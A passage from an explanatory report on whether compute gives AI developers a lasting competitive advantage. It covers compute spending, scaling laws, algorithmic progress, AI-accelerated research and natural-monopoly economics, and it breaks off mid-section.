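# Compute as a competitive advantage for AI developers, and what it means for prices and model quality

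## What a moat is and what AI developers spend compute on

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI models, which are programs that write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks, and charge people to use them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest ability available at the time. Building one and running it for customers takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working for months. The industry calls the chips and their computing time *compute*, and it is these companies' largest expense. One common view is that the developer with the most compute will stay ahead permanently because no one else can get as much. The opposing view is that compute protects no one because anyone with money can buy it, and that data, know-how, products or a large customer base matter more.

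AI developers sell their models mainly in two ways. Businesses that build a model into their own software pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word, and sellers quote prices per million tokens. Individuals and offices more often pay a monthly subscription for a chat or coding product. OpenAI also sells advertising, which by August 2026 was bringing in $1 billion a year, though more than half of its revenue comes from business customers, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 each over the previous twelve months, and about 250 worth more than $10 million, according to the prospectus for its planned share sale, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

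Developers rent most of their compute. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, since May 2026, SpaceX. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) notes the oddity that the first three are also its investors, customers and competitors. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a little over half of its operating expenses, against revenue of $11.6 billion. By early November the company had committed to spending about $895.4 billion in later years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of around $600 billion in February 2026 and had raised it to $856 billion by July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

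### Training, research and inference

AI developers use compute for training, research and inference. Training compute produces the final version of a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months. Research compute goes into the experiments and trial runs that lead up to a model, including models that are never released. Inference compute runs the finished model each time somebody uses it.

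The final training run, which is often what people mean by a model's cost, is a small part of the total. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and about $2 billion on inference. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went into the final runs of models OpenAI released. These figures are rough because they are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The pattern is similar at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research and training compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

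If nine tenths of the money goes to finding out what works, a rival that already knows what works can avoid much of that spending. We would then expect followers to spend a higher share on final runs. MiniMax does, but its share falls to about 12% when Denain and Wu exclude its video model, whose cost they could only estimate within a wide range. Z.ai's share is hardly higher. It is plausible that copying saves much of the money, but the spending data do little to confirm it.

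Adding staff and everything else gives the following picture, again from Epoch AI, in millions of dollars:

| Developer and period | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Staff and other | Compute as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 70% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 134 | 57% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 120 | 62% |

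The Anthropic row rests on press reports of the company's own projections, so it is the least certain of the three.

### Fixed cost, marginal cost and scale

Research and training compute are a fixed cost because the developer pays the same amount however many people use the model. The marginal cost, which here is the cost of serving one million more tokens, is mainly inference.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to serve. Then

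average cost per million tokens = ($1 billion ÷ millions of tokens sold) + $1.

If a developer sells 10^15 tokens, its $1 billion development cost comes to $1 per million tokens, and its average cost is $2 per million. If it sells 10^16 tokens, the development cost falls to 10 cents per million and the average cost to $1.10. At a market price of $1.50, the smaller developer loses $500 million and the larger one makes $4 billion, with the same model and the same chips. Economists call this fall in average cost economies of scale. The benefit shrinks fairly quickly, though, and another tenfold increase in sales only lowers the average cost from $1.10 to $1.01.

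Returns to compute are how much better a model becomes when more compute goes into it, which researchers describe with scaling laws. Returns to compute and economies of scale can each exist without the other. If extra compute stopped improving models, the biggest seller would still have the cheapest tokens, but they would be of the same quality as everyone else's.

The two work together, however. In the example, the developer with 10^16 tokens of sales could spend $10 billion on its model instead of $1 billion and have an average cost of $2, the same as the smaller developer with its $1 billion model. Customers would then be choosing between two models that cost the same to supply, one of which cost ten times as much to develop. How much that helps the larger developer depends on the returns to compute.

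Real developers do behave this way. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's report on its audited accounts. Its cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running models, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. Research and development is a fixed cost only in the sense that it doesn't depend on how much customers use the models. OpenAI can choose to raise it, and it more than doubled the amount in a year. Revenue grew even faster, so research and development fell from about $2.10 to about $1.50 per dollar of revenue. That is an economy of scale, but research and development still cost more than the company's entire revenue.

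### Moats, leads, barriers and size

The investor Warren Buffett popularized the word *moat* in business. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) quotes a 1999 article in which Buffett told investors to look for a company's competitive advantage and "above all, the durability of that advantage". Here, a moat is an advantage that lets a firm earn above-normal profit for years because rivals cannot copy or buy it. Above-normal profit is more than the firm's investors could have earned on an equally risky investment.

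A firm that is ahead now has a lead, which may not last. For example, it may have the best model this month, or the most chips this year while its competitors have theirs on order.

A barrier to entry is a cost that a newcomer must pay before it can sell anything and that established firms have already paid. Economists have disagreed about the exact definition since the 1950s. Barriers keep out new competitors, but they don't stop established firms from undercutting one another. If a frontier model cost $20 billion to build and six companies had each spent that much, the barrier would be very high, but none of the six would have a moat against the others.

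Size alone doesn't protect a developer either, and it can be a burden. Anthropic has promised to pay $895.4 billion, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers have made no matching promise and can leave whenever they like.

An advantage is a moat if a rival with equal money would still be behind after two years. Assuming equal money rules out advantages that come only from size. Two years is long enough for most leads to disappear, because OpenAI and Anthropic typically release a new model about every eight weeks, or a dozen or so in that time. If the rival would still be behind, the leading firm has something the rival can neither buy nor work out for itself.

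Nobody can test this by experiment, so the evidence is indirect and comes from how fast followers have caught up, what they spent, and whether they could get the chips. One small piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, when the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year deals. Developers that need compute quickly pay more than those that can wait, so at least part of the advantage of having compute today is a temporary lead.

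### The 2023 Google memo

The public dispute about moats in AI goes back to a leaked Google memo. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at the company, circulated it internally in early April 2023. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), adding that it disagreed with the memo. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that July that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, though he hadn't read it in detail. On the day it was published, the programmer Simon Willison called it the most interesting thing he had read about language models in a while (Willison, 2023, *Leaked Google document*).

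Sernau based his case on what happened after somebody leaked the parameters of Meta's LLaMA models in early March 2023. Parameters are the numbers that make up a trained model, so the leak in effect made LLaMA an open-weight model, one that anybody with enough chips can run and change. Outsiders then improved it very quickly, mainly with LoRA, a technique that stores an update to a model in a compressed form, up to several thousand times smaller than the full set of changes, so that a round of further training cost about $100. The updates also stack, so one person could build on another's improvement. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch loses these improvements, and Sernau concluded that giant models were slowing Google down. "We have no secret sauce", he wrote. He argued that researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking what they knew with them, and that customers would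 not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He expected open models to eventually eclipse OpenAI too.

Sernau's evidence for this was weaker than it looked. One of his best examples was Vicuna, a modified LLaMA that cost $300 to train and supposedly matched Google's own chatbot. But the $300 covered only the last step of training. Meta had paid for the earlier steps, and Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that people had copied from ChatGPT. GPT-4 graded the results, a method that Sernau himself called suspect. In a test of a second model, Koala, "more than 50%" of users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference, so the figure counted ties in Koala's favor. These examples show that following the leading developers was cheap in 2023, but they are little evidence of what it costs to lead.

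Sernau has been right for more than three years about how well other developers can follow the leaders. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in 2026, and by about three before that, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026). Open models small enough to run on a personal computer catch up to any given frontier level within about a year, and Epoch AI reasonably concludes that a company would struggle to defend a lead based on any fixed level of ability. Open models supplied about 70% of paid tokens in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many developers' models.

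He was wrong about what people would pay for. In that same month on OpenRouter, closed models cost 6.2 times as much per token as open ones and still took 72% of the money. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so it's hard to attribute their spending to habit. Some of the premium may reflect harder tasks going to closed models, but that is itself a difference in quality. OpenAI has not gone under, and it and Anthropic now take 86% of corporate spending on AI, by Nicolas's count. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later.

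Sernau also failed to foresee in the memo who would make the open models, picturing "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". The serious open-weight models of 2026 come from companies like Z.ai, which spent $183 million on research and training compute in six months. That is much less than OpenAI spent, but far more than one person working on a laptop would spend.

Nicolas concludes from this that a moat is the wrong thing to look for. Each model loses its advantage within months, but by then the leading developers have released the next one and can charge a premium for that instead. This seems a fair description of the market, but it doesn't explain why the same companies keep staying ahead. If they do so because they have more compute than anyone else can get, then a lead they renew every few months would pass the two-year test, and compute would be the moat.

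### The argument for compute

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its ability to build frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". That much hardly anyone disputes. To get from there to a moat, an argument needs four premises:

1. More compute keeps making better models.
2. The cost of a frontier model leaves room for only a few developers.
3. Rivals cannot get the same compute.
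4. Nothing else makes up for having less.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. If more compute doesn't produce better models, extra chips only make tokens cheaper. If the market has room for many developers, newcomers will keep entering until profits fall to ordinary levels. If rivals can get the same compute, the advantage is a lead rather than a moat. The last premise is perhaps the most contested. A shortage of chips may lead smaller developers to find cleverer methods, as Epoch AI observes of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its efficiency. But testing whether a method works at scale also takes compute, and the big developers have more of it.

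The premise about cost needs some care because the two-year test assumes that the rival already has the money. In practice someone has to provide it, and they will do so only if they expect one more frontier developer to earn enough to repay them. The premise about access has to hold for large companies as well as start-ups, which are fairly easy to shut out. The developer with the *most* compute has a moat only if Google, Microsoft, Meta and its other large rivals can't match it, and some of them own the data centres that it rents. The following sections take the premises in this order, with two sections on the last.

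## Whether more compute keeps producing better models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads a vast amount of text and at each point gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers track progress with the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over text it has not seen before. A lower loss is better, and a model that gives the correct token a probability of 14% every time has a loss of about 1.97.

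### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text at OpenAI and recorded the loss of each. On a chart with logarithmic axes, loss against compute came out as nearly a straight line, which means that it follows a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. A tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

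Those are poor returns by the standards of most industries, but they are very regular, which made them valuable. A developer could train a series of cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and predict the loss of a model a hundred times larger before paying to train it.

Kaplan's group advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model and comparatively little on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed with more than 400 training runs at DeepMind that this was a mistake. Parameters and text should grow in the same proportion. To demonstrate it they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of text, and it scored more than seven points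 higher on MMLU, a wide-ranging exam for language models. Their formula for loss is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The 406 and 411 are constants that make the curve fit the runs. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations. The 1.69 is a floor. It stands for the part of text that no one could predict, such as a stranger's phone number, and extra compute does nothing to lower it.

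Chinchilla's parameter count and amount of training text give a predicted loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and text, lowers it to 1.86. The fall is only about 4% because more compute can't reduce most of the remaining loss. Another tenfold increase gives 1.81.

Newer measurements of the exponents differ somewhat from Hoffmann's. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists results from several groups. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) got values slightly above Hoffmann's, while Merrill and colleagues (2026) got clearly lower ones, 0.18 to 0.25, for three families of models. With these lower exponents, ten times the compute removes 19 to 25% of the loss above the floor, compared with 28 to 32% with Hoffmann's. The groups trained different models on different text, so it isn't clear that returns have got worse over time. Published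 estimates range from 0.18 to 0.37, which leaves it uncertain how much a tenfold advantage in compute is worth.

### From loss to ability

A 4% reduction in loss from ten times the compute can be a large improvement, even though it sounds small and nobody pays for a lower loss for its own sake.

Loss is averaged over all tokens, and most are easy to predict, such as the word after "on the other", so a small drop in loss can reflect a large improvement on the hard ones. Suppose one token in twenty depends on following an argument, and those tokens account for the entire drop in average loss from 1.94 to about 1.87. Their loss could then fall from 4.0 to 2.6, and the model's probability of getting them right would roughly quadruple, from 1.8% to 7.4%.

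Errors also compound over a long task, so a small gain in per-step accuracy can make a model much more useful to customers. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%.

A small fall in loss can matter, but no theory predicts how much it will improve a model's ability to do a task such as writing a legal brief. Researchers find out by training the model and testing it. Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that much of the abruptness came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that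 the curves became smooth when they gave partial credit. Small gains in accuracy at each step can still produce a large gain on tasks where every step must be right, and customers often need the whole answer to be right. So a developer can forecast the loss of its next model quite well and still not know which new tasks the model will do.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024 the leading developers put nearly all their training compute into pretraining. That September OpenAI released o1, the first of what the industry calls reasoning models, which made two other uses of compute important.

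One way to get better answers with more compute is reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, a program or another model checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The other is to have the trained model write out a long chain of working before it answers. Longer working generally gives better answers, but it uses inference compute, which the developer pays for again with each request.

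Returns to reinforcement learning have a different shape from returns to pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure them and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems that the model solves after compute C, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Scores rise quickly through the middle and then level off at A. The ceiling is specific to the starting model, training method and set of problems, so a developer that has reached it can start again from a bigger pretrained model or with harder problems. But if none of these change, more compute eventually stops raising scores, which is not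 true of pretraining.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), used OpenAI's charts of scores on a mathematics exam to compare reinforcement learning with longer reasoning. Raising the score from about 20% to about 80% took roughly a hundred times as much reasoning compute, or roughly ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning compute. Returns diminish steeply for both, and on this evidence more steeply for reinforcement learning. For longer reasoning, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, also reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles on a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

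Models improved so quickly in 2025 largely because reinforcement learning started from a very small base. If it takes up 1% of a training run's compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total. If it takes up half, the same tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, includes a comment that xAI had already spent similar amounts of compute on pretraining and reinforcement learning for its Grok model. A developer in that position can no longer scale up reinforcement learning tenfold without greatly increasing its total compute.

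*METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, goes further and concludes that ability depends less on compute than people had believed. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Historically, training compute and time horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year. In 2024 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every three and a half months, which is nearly elevenfold a year, while compute costs rose no faster than before. The post's tentative forecast is that progress will slow in 2026 and 2027, as we would expect if the gains had come from a small base. Progress hasn't slowed so far, for reasons to do with algorithms.

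### Algorithmic progress

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year because researchers find better model designs, training methods and ways to choose training text. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year.

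Current estimates are close to that. According to i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, which summarises a Google DeepMind report, algorithms improve by a factor of 3 or more a year, hardware by a factor of about 1.5, and investment grows by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying the hardware and investment factors gives compute growth of about 3.75 times a year. That is in line with the three- to fourfold growth above. It also fits an Epoch AI estimate, on the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

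Training costs have grown at about the same rate for a decade. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. OpenAI's research and development spending, which covers more than training, grew about as fast in 2025.

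Researchers often combine these rates into *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

1.5 (hardware) × 2.5 (investment) × 3 (algorithms) ≈ 11 times a year

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of that growth, extra spending for about 38% and better chips for about 17%. Compute, which combines spending and chips, therefore accounts for about 55%, and more than two thirds of that comes from developers spending more money.

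Algorithmic progress keeps lowering the cost of matching earlier frontier models, but a developer with more compute can keep its lead because it uses the better algorithms too. If a discovery makes training three times as efficient for everybody, a developer with ten times the compute of a rival still has ten times the effective compute. Discoveries spread through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and open-weight models. Some of them help the leader more than its rivals. Epoch AI points out that the efficiency gains from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, grow with the amount of compute a developer uses.

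If effective compute grows 11-fold a year for everyone, a tenfold compute advantage gives a developer a lead of about eleven months, and a twofold advantage gives about three and a half. Better algorithms don't close the gap by themselves, since both sides improve at the same rate. But three and a half months is a short lead in an industry where the top developers release a new model about every eight weeks. This report later discusses whether followers can catch up faster by learning from the leaders' models.

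### What Google and Anthropic reported in 2026

Developers know what went into their models, so their explanations for improvements are useful, with some allowance for self-interest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released that autumn, states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had taken over some parts of the research while people stayed involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more organizational investment.

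This is about as direct an endorsement of the first premise as a developer is likely to give, but it is not very precise. Google increased compute and organizational effort together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

Google's account also changed within weeks. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview of 29 November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to design, train and debug their successors. This statement and the October one can both be true, because new algorithms get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI might be helping a great deal while only keeping progress at its old pace. Still, the October statement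 deserves more weight because it comes from a formal risk assessment, while the November one comes from an interview about how well the company is doing.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing its training compute, its staffing and the performance of its unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

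When Anthropic's Claude Mythos turned out to be much stronger than its predecessors, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the improvement might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, guessed that Mythos took around 10^27 operations, which is roughly on the industry's long-run trend but possibly above Anthropic's own. METR saw the company's actual figures, so its finding should replace these guesses, but it is hard for anyone else to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

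Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling in the pace of progress implies. With the growth rates above, effective compute would have to grow about 127-fold in a year (11.25 × 11.25) for progress to go twice as fast. If chips still contribute a factor of 3.75, algorithms must contribute a factor of 34 instead of 3, which is more than three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra's own assumptions give a slightly smaller speed-up in algorithms, of two to three times.

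Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula:

rate of discovery = k × √(research labour × experiment compute)

where k is a constant. If experiment compute doesn't change, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research labour. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find, Cotra settles on about ten times, and Anthropic's staff say that AI speeds them up by about twelve.

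That extra labour is AI, which runs on chips, so compute used to supply one of the two inputs in this formula and now supplies a growing part of both. In April 2026 Epoch AI called this a wildcard, because companies with the most compute could run more copies of the best models on their own research, and the gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Epoch AI thought the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years, but at Anthropic the change seems to have taken about six months.

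The comparison between the two companies doesn't fit this neatly, because Google, which is large enough to rent compute to Anthropic, reported the smaller acceleration. Having chips evidently doesn't guarantee this much acceleration.

### Objections to the premise

The most common objection, that returns to compute diminish, is correct, since each further step in ability takes about ten times the compute of the last. Ability has kept rising steadily because effective compute has grown exponentially, but part of that growth can't last. Investment that rises 2.5-fold a year rises almost a hundredfold in five years. At that rate, the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released, which cost about $500 million in 2024, would cost about $49 billion in 2029. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. Progress would slow markedly but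 remain substantial, at about 60% of its present speed on a logarithmic scale, or less, since new algorithms also depend on compute for experiments.

METR looked for signs of a slowdown at Anthropic and observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from speeding up further, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers can't check it. The finding also reflects the combined effect of everything Anthropic does, so returns to compute alone could be falling while better algorithms make up the difference.

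Another objection is that developers will run out of text. Hoffmann's formula shows why this would hurt. Starting from Chinchilla, the loss changes as follows:

| Training compute | Loss if text grows with the model | Loss if text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 1.86 | 1.89 |
| 100 times | 1.81 | 1.87 |

Without new training text, the first tenfold increase in compute gives roughly 60% of the normal gain, and the second roughly 40%. Hao and Merrill use a stricter formula, in which adding parameters soon stops improving a model trained on a fixed amount of text. In their analysis, the industry's current growth in training spending doesn't make commercial sense if text is the limit.

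Villalobos, Ho, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are around 300 trillion tokens of public human text, and expected developers to use them up between 2026 and 2032. A training run that used all of this text, with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, which is 27 times the guess for Mythos, or about two and a half years of growth at the current rate. The limit on pretraining with public text is therefore fairly near. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit because the model produces its own training material by attempting problems, and a developer that can write and check new problems doesn't run out. But producing that material takes chips, so a shortage of text would probably make compute matter more.

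The third objection is that progress is hard to measure. Once models answer nearly every question in a test correctly, the test can't show whether the next model is better. Researchers therefore combine many tests into one index, but the result depends on how they combine them. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may also tune its models to its internal tests, which would make its progress look faster than it is.

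*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November review of publicly available models, found that the abilities most useful for AI research were getting harder to measure even as they improved quickly. Measuring time horizons avoids part of the problem, because evaluators can always write longer tasks. But to use week-long tasks, they have to write them and pay skilled people to spend a week on each one to find out how long it takes.

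## Whether the cost of a frontier model leaves room for only a few developers

If more compute keeps making models better, developers have a reason to keep spending more on them, and most have to earn the money back from the same customers. The argument that compute is a competitive advantage depends on this spending leaving room for only a few developers. That could happen because one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several can, or because firms that compete on quality keep raising the cost of competing.

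### Natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if a single firm can supply the whole market at a lower cost than two or more firms could. Water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same street costs as much as the first and brings nobody any more water. The economist William Baumol gave the modern definition in 1977. If C(q) is the cost of producing q units, the industry is a natural monopoly when

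C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of dividing the output between two firms, and likewise for three or more.

A model that costs F to develop and c per unit to serve has a total cost of C(q) = F + cq for q units. This cost function always passes the test, because two firms would pay F twice, so the size of the extra cost is what matters. In the earlier example, a model cost $1 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to serve. If customers want 10^16 tokens, one firm can supply them for $11 billion. Two firms that each develop a model would spend $12 billion in total, or 9% more, and ten firms would spend $20 billion.

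Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable foundation models, which firms can adapt to many uses, tends towards natural monopoly. Korinek and Vipra (2024) set out the reasoning more fully in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, adapting the model to a particular use is a smaller one, and running it costs comparatively little per customer, which creates economies of scale. There are also economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can plan holidays and check computer code, so a developer that sells to all kinds of customers can spread the pretraining cost over more uses than one that sells only to hospitals.

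*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* lists scarce talent, data and compute among the barriers that push the market toward a few developers. It also raises the concern that a dominant developer would take over the businesses that build on its model, where competition would otherwise keep prices down.

The market at first became more competitive. When Vipra and Korinek circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by users' choices between two answers. Korinek and Vipra now called the competition fierce and treated concentration as a future risk.

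The count of 16 is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 was 20 months old by then and better algorithms alone would have cut the compute needed to match it about sixfold. The scores at the top of the leaderboard are more informative. They imply that users would have preferred the best model to the second-best, from Google, about 55% of the time, and to the fourth-best, from Anthropic, about 58% of the time. So four companies had each paid for a frontier model at the same time, and users rated the models similarly.

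One company could still have supplied everybody for less. But nobody is trying to minimise the industry's total cost, and each group of investors would rather pay for one more model in the hope that theirs survives.

### Costs that rivals drive up

The economist John Sutton had a different explanation for why a few firms continue to dominate some industries. His *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Large markets could support many makers of products that differ little, such as flour, but a few firms kept a large share of the market for heavily advertised products, such as breakfast cereal, however big that market was.

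Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a flour mill is largely fixed, while a cereal maker chooses how much to spend on advertising. In a bigger market, a dollar of advertising reaches more buyers, so each firm has reason to spend more, and its rivals have to keep up or lose customers. Economists call this kind of chosen spending an endogenous sunk cost. Spending on research to improve products works the same way.

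To see how fixed costs affect the number of firms, suppose that firms keep entering the market as long as an equal share of the industry's gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) covers each firm's fixed cost.

| Industry's gross profit | Fixed cost of each firm | Firms the market supports |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 400 | 25 | 16 |
| 400 | 100 | 4 |

If the market grows and the fixed cost stays at 25, there is room for twelve more firms, but if competition for the larger market raises the fixed cost to 100, no more firms can enter and each of the existing four spends four times as much.

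The example leaves out that entry lowers prices, so the gross profit shrinks as firms arrive. A standard model, which goes back to the French mathematician Cournot, allows for this. Each firm decides how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells. If customers spend a fixed sum S in total and there are n equal firms, the industry's gross profit is S/n and each firm gets S/n². Firms enter until that equals the fixed cost F, which gives

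n = √(S / F)

With S = 400 and F = 25, there are four firms and a gross profit of 100, as in the top row of the table. If customers spend four times as much, the number of firms only doubles, to eight. If F also rises to 100, the market again supports only four. Price competition therefore leaves room for fewer newcomers than the table suggests, and if fixed costs rise in proportion to spending, there is room for none.

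Both versions assume that fixed costs rise in step with the market. That happens only if quality comes mainly from fixed spending, as it does when a developer trains a larger model. Enough customers must also agree on which model is better, which economists call vertical differentiation, and switch to it.

AI developers do seem to race in this way. Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival took first place on the leaderboard, for example after Google did so in August 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this will spend nearly all the money it can raise.

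Anthropic's accounts fit the theory less neatly. The company spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, against $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. That spending grew a little over fourfold while revenue grew thirteenfold. If the whole industry looked like this, the market would have been making room for more developers. In the third quarter, however, compute rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Part of the rise came from the high price of short-term compute. But Anthropic also has $69.8 billion of commitments falling due in the twelve months after September, so its spending is likely to catch up with at least some of the revenue growth.

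### How much of the compute bill is fixed

Costs favor a single supplier more strongly when more of the compute goes to research and training and less to serving customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, while its cost of revenue was $2.4 billion. On these figures, four fifths of the combined cost is fixed.

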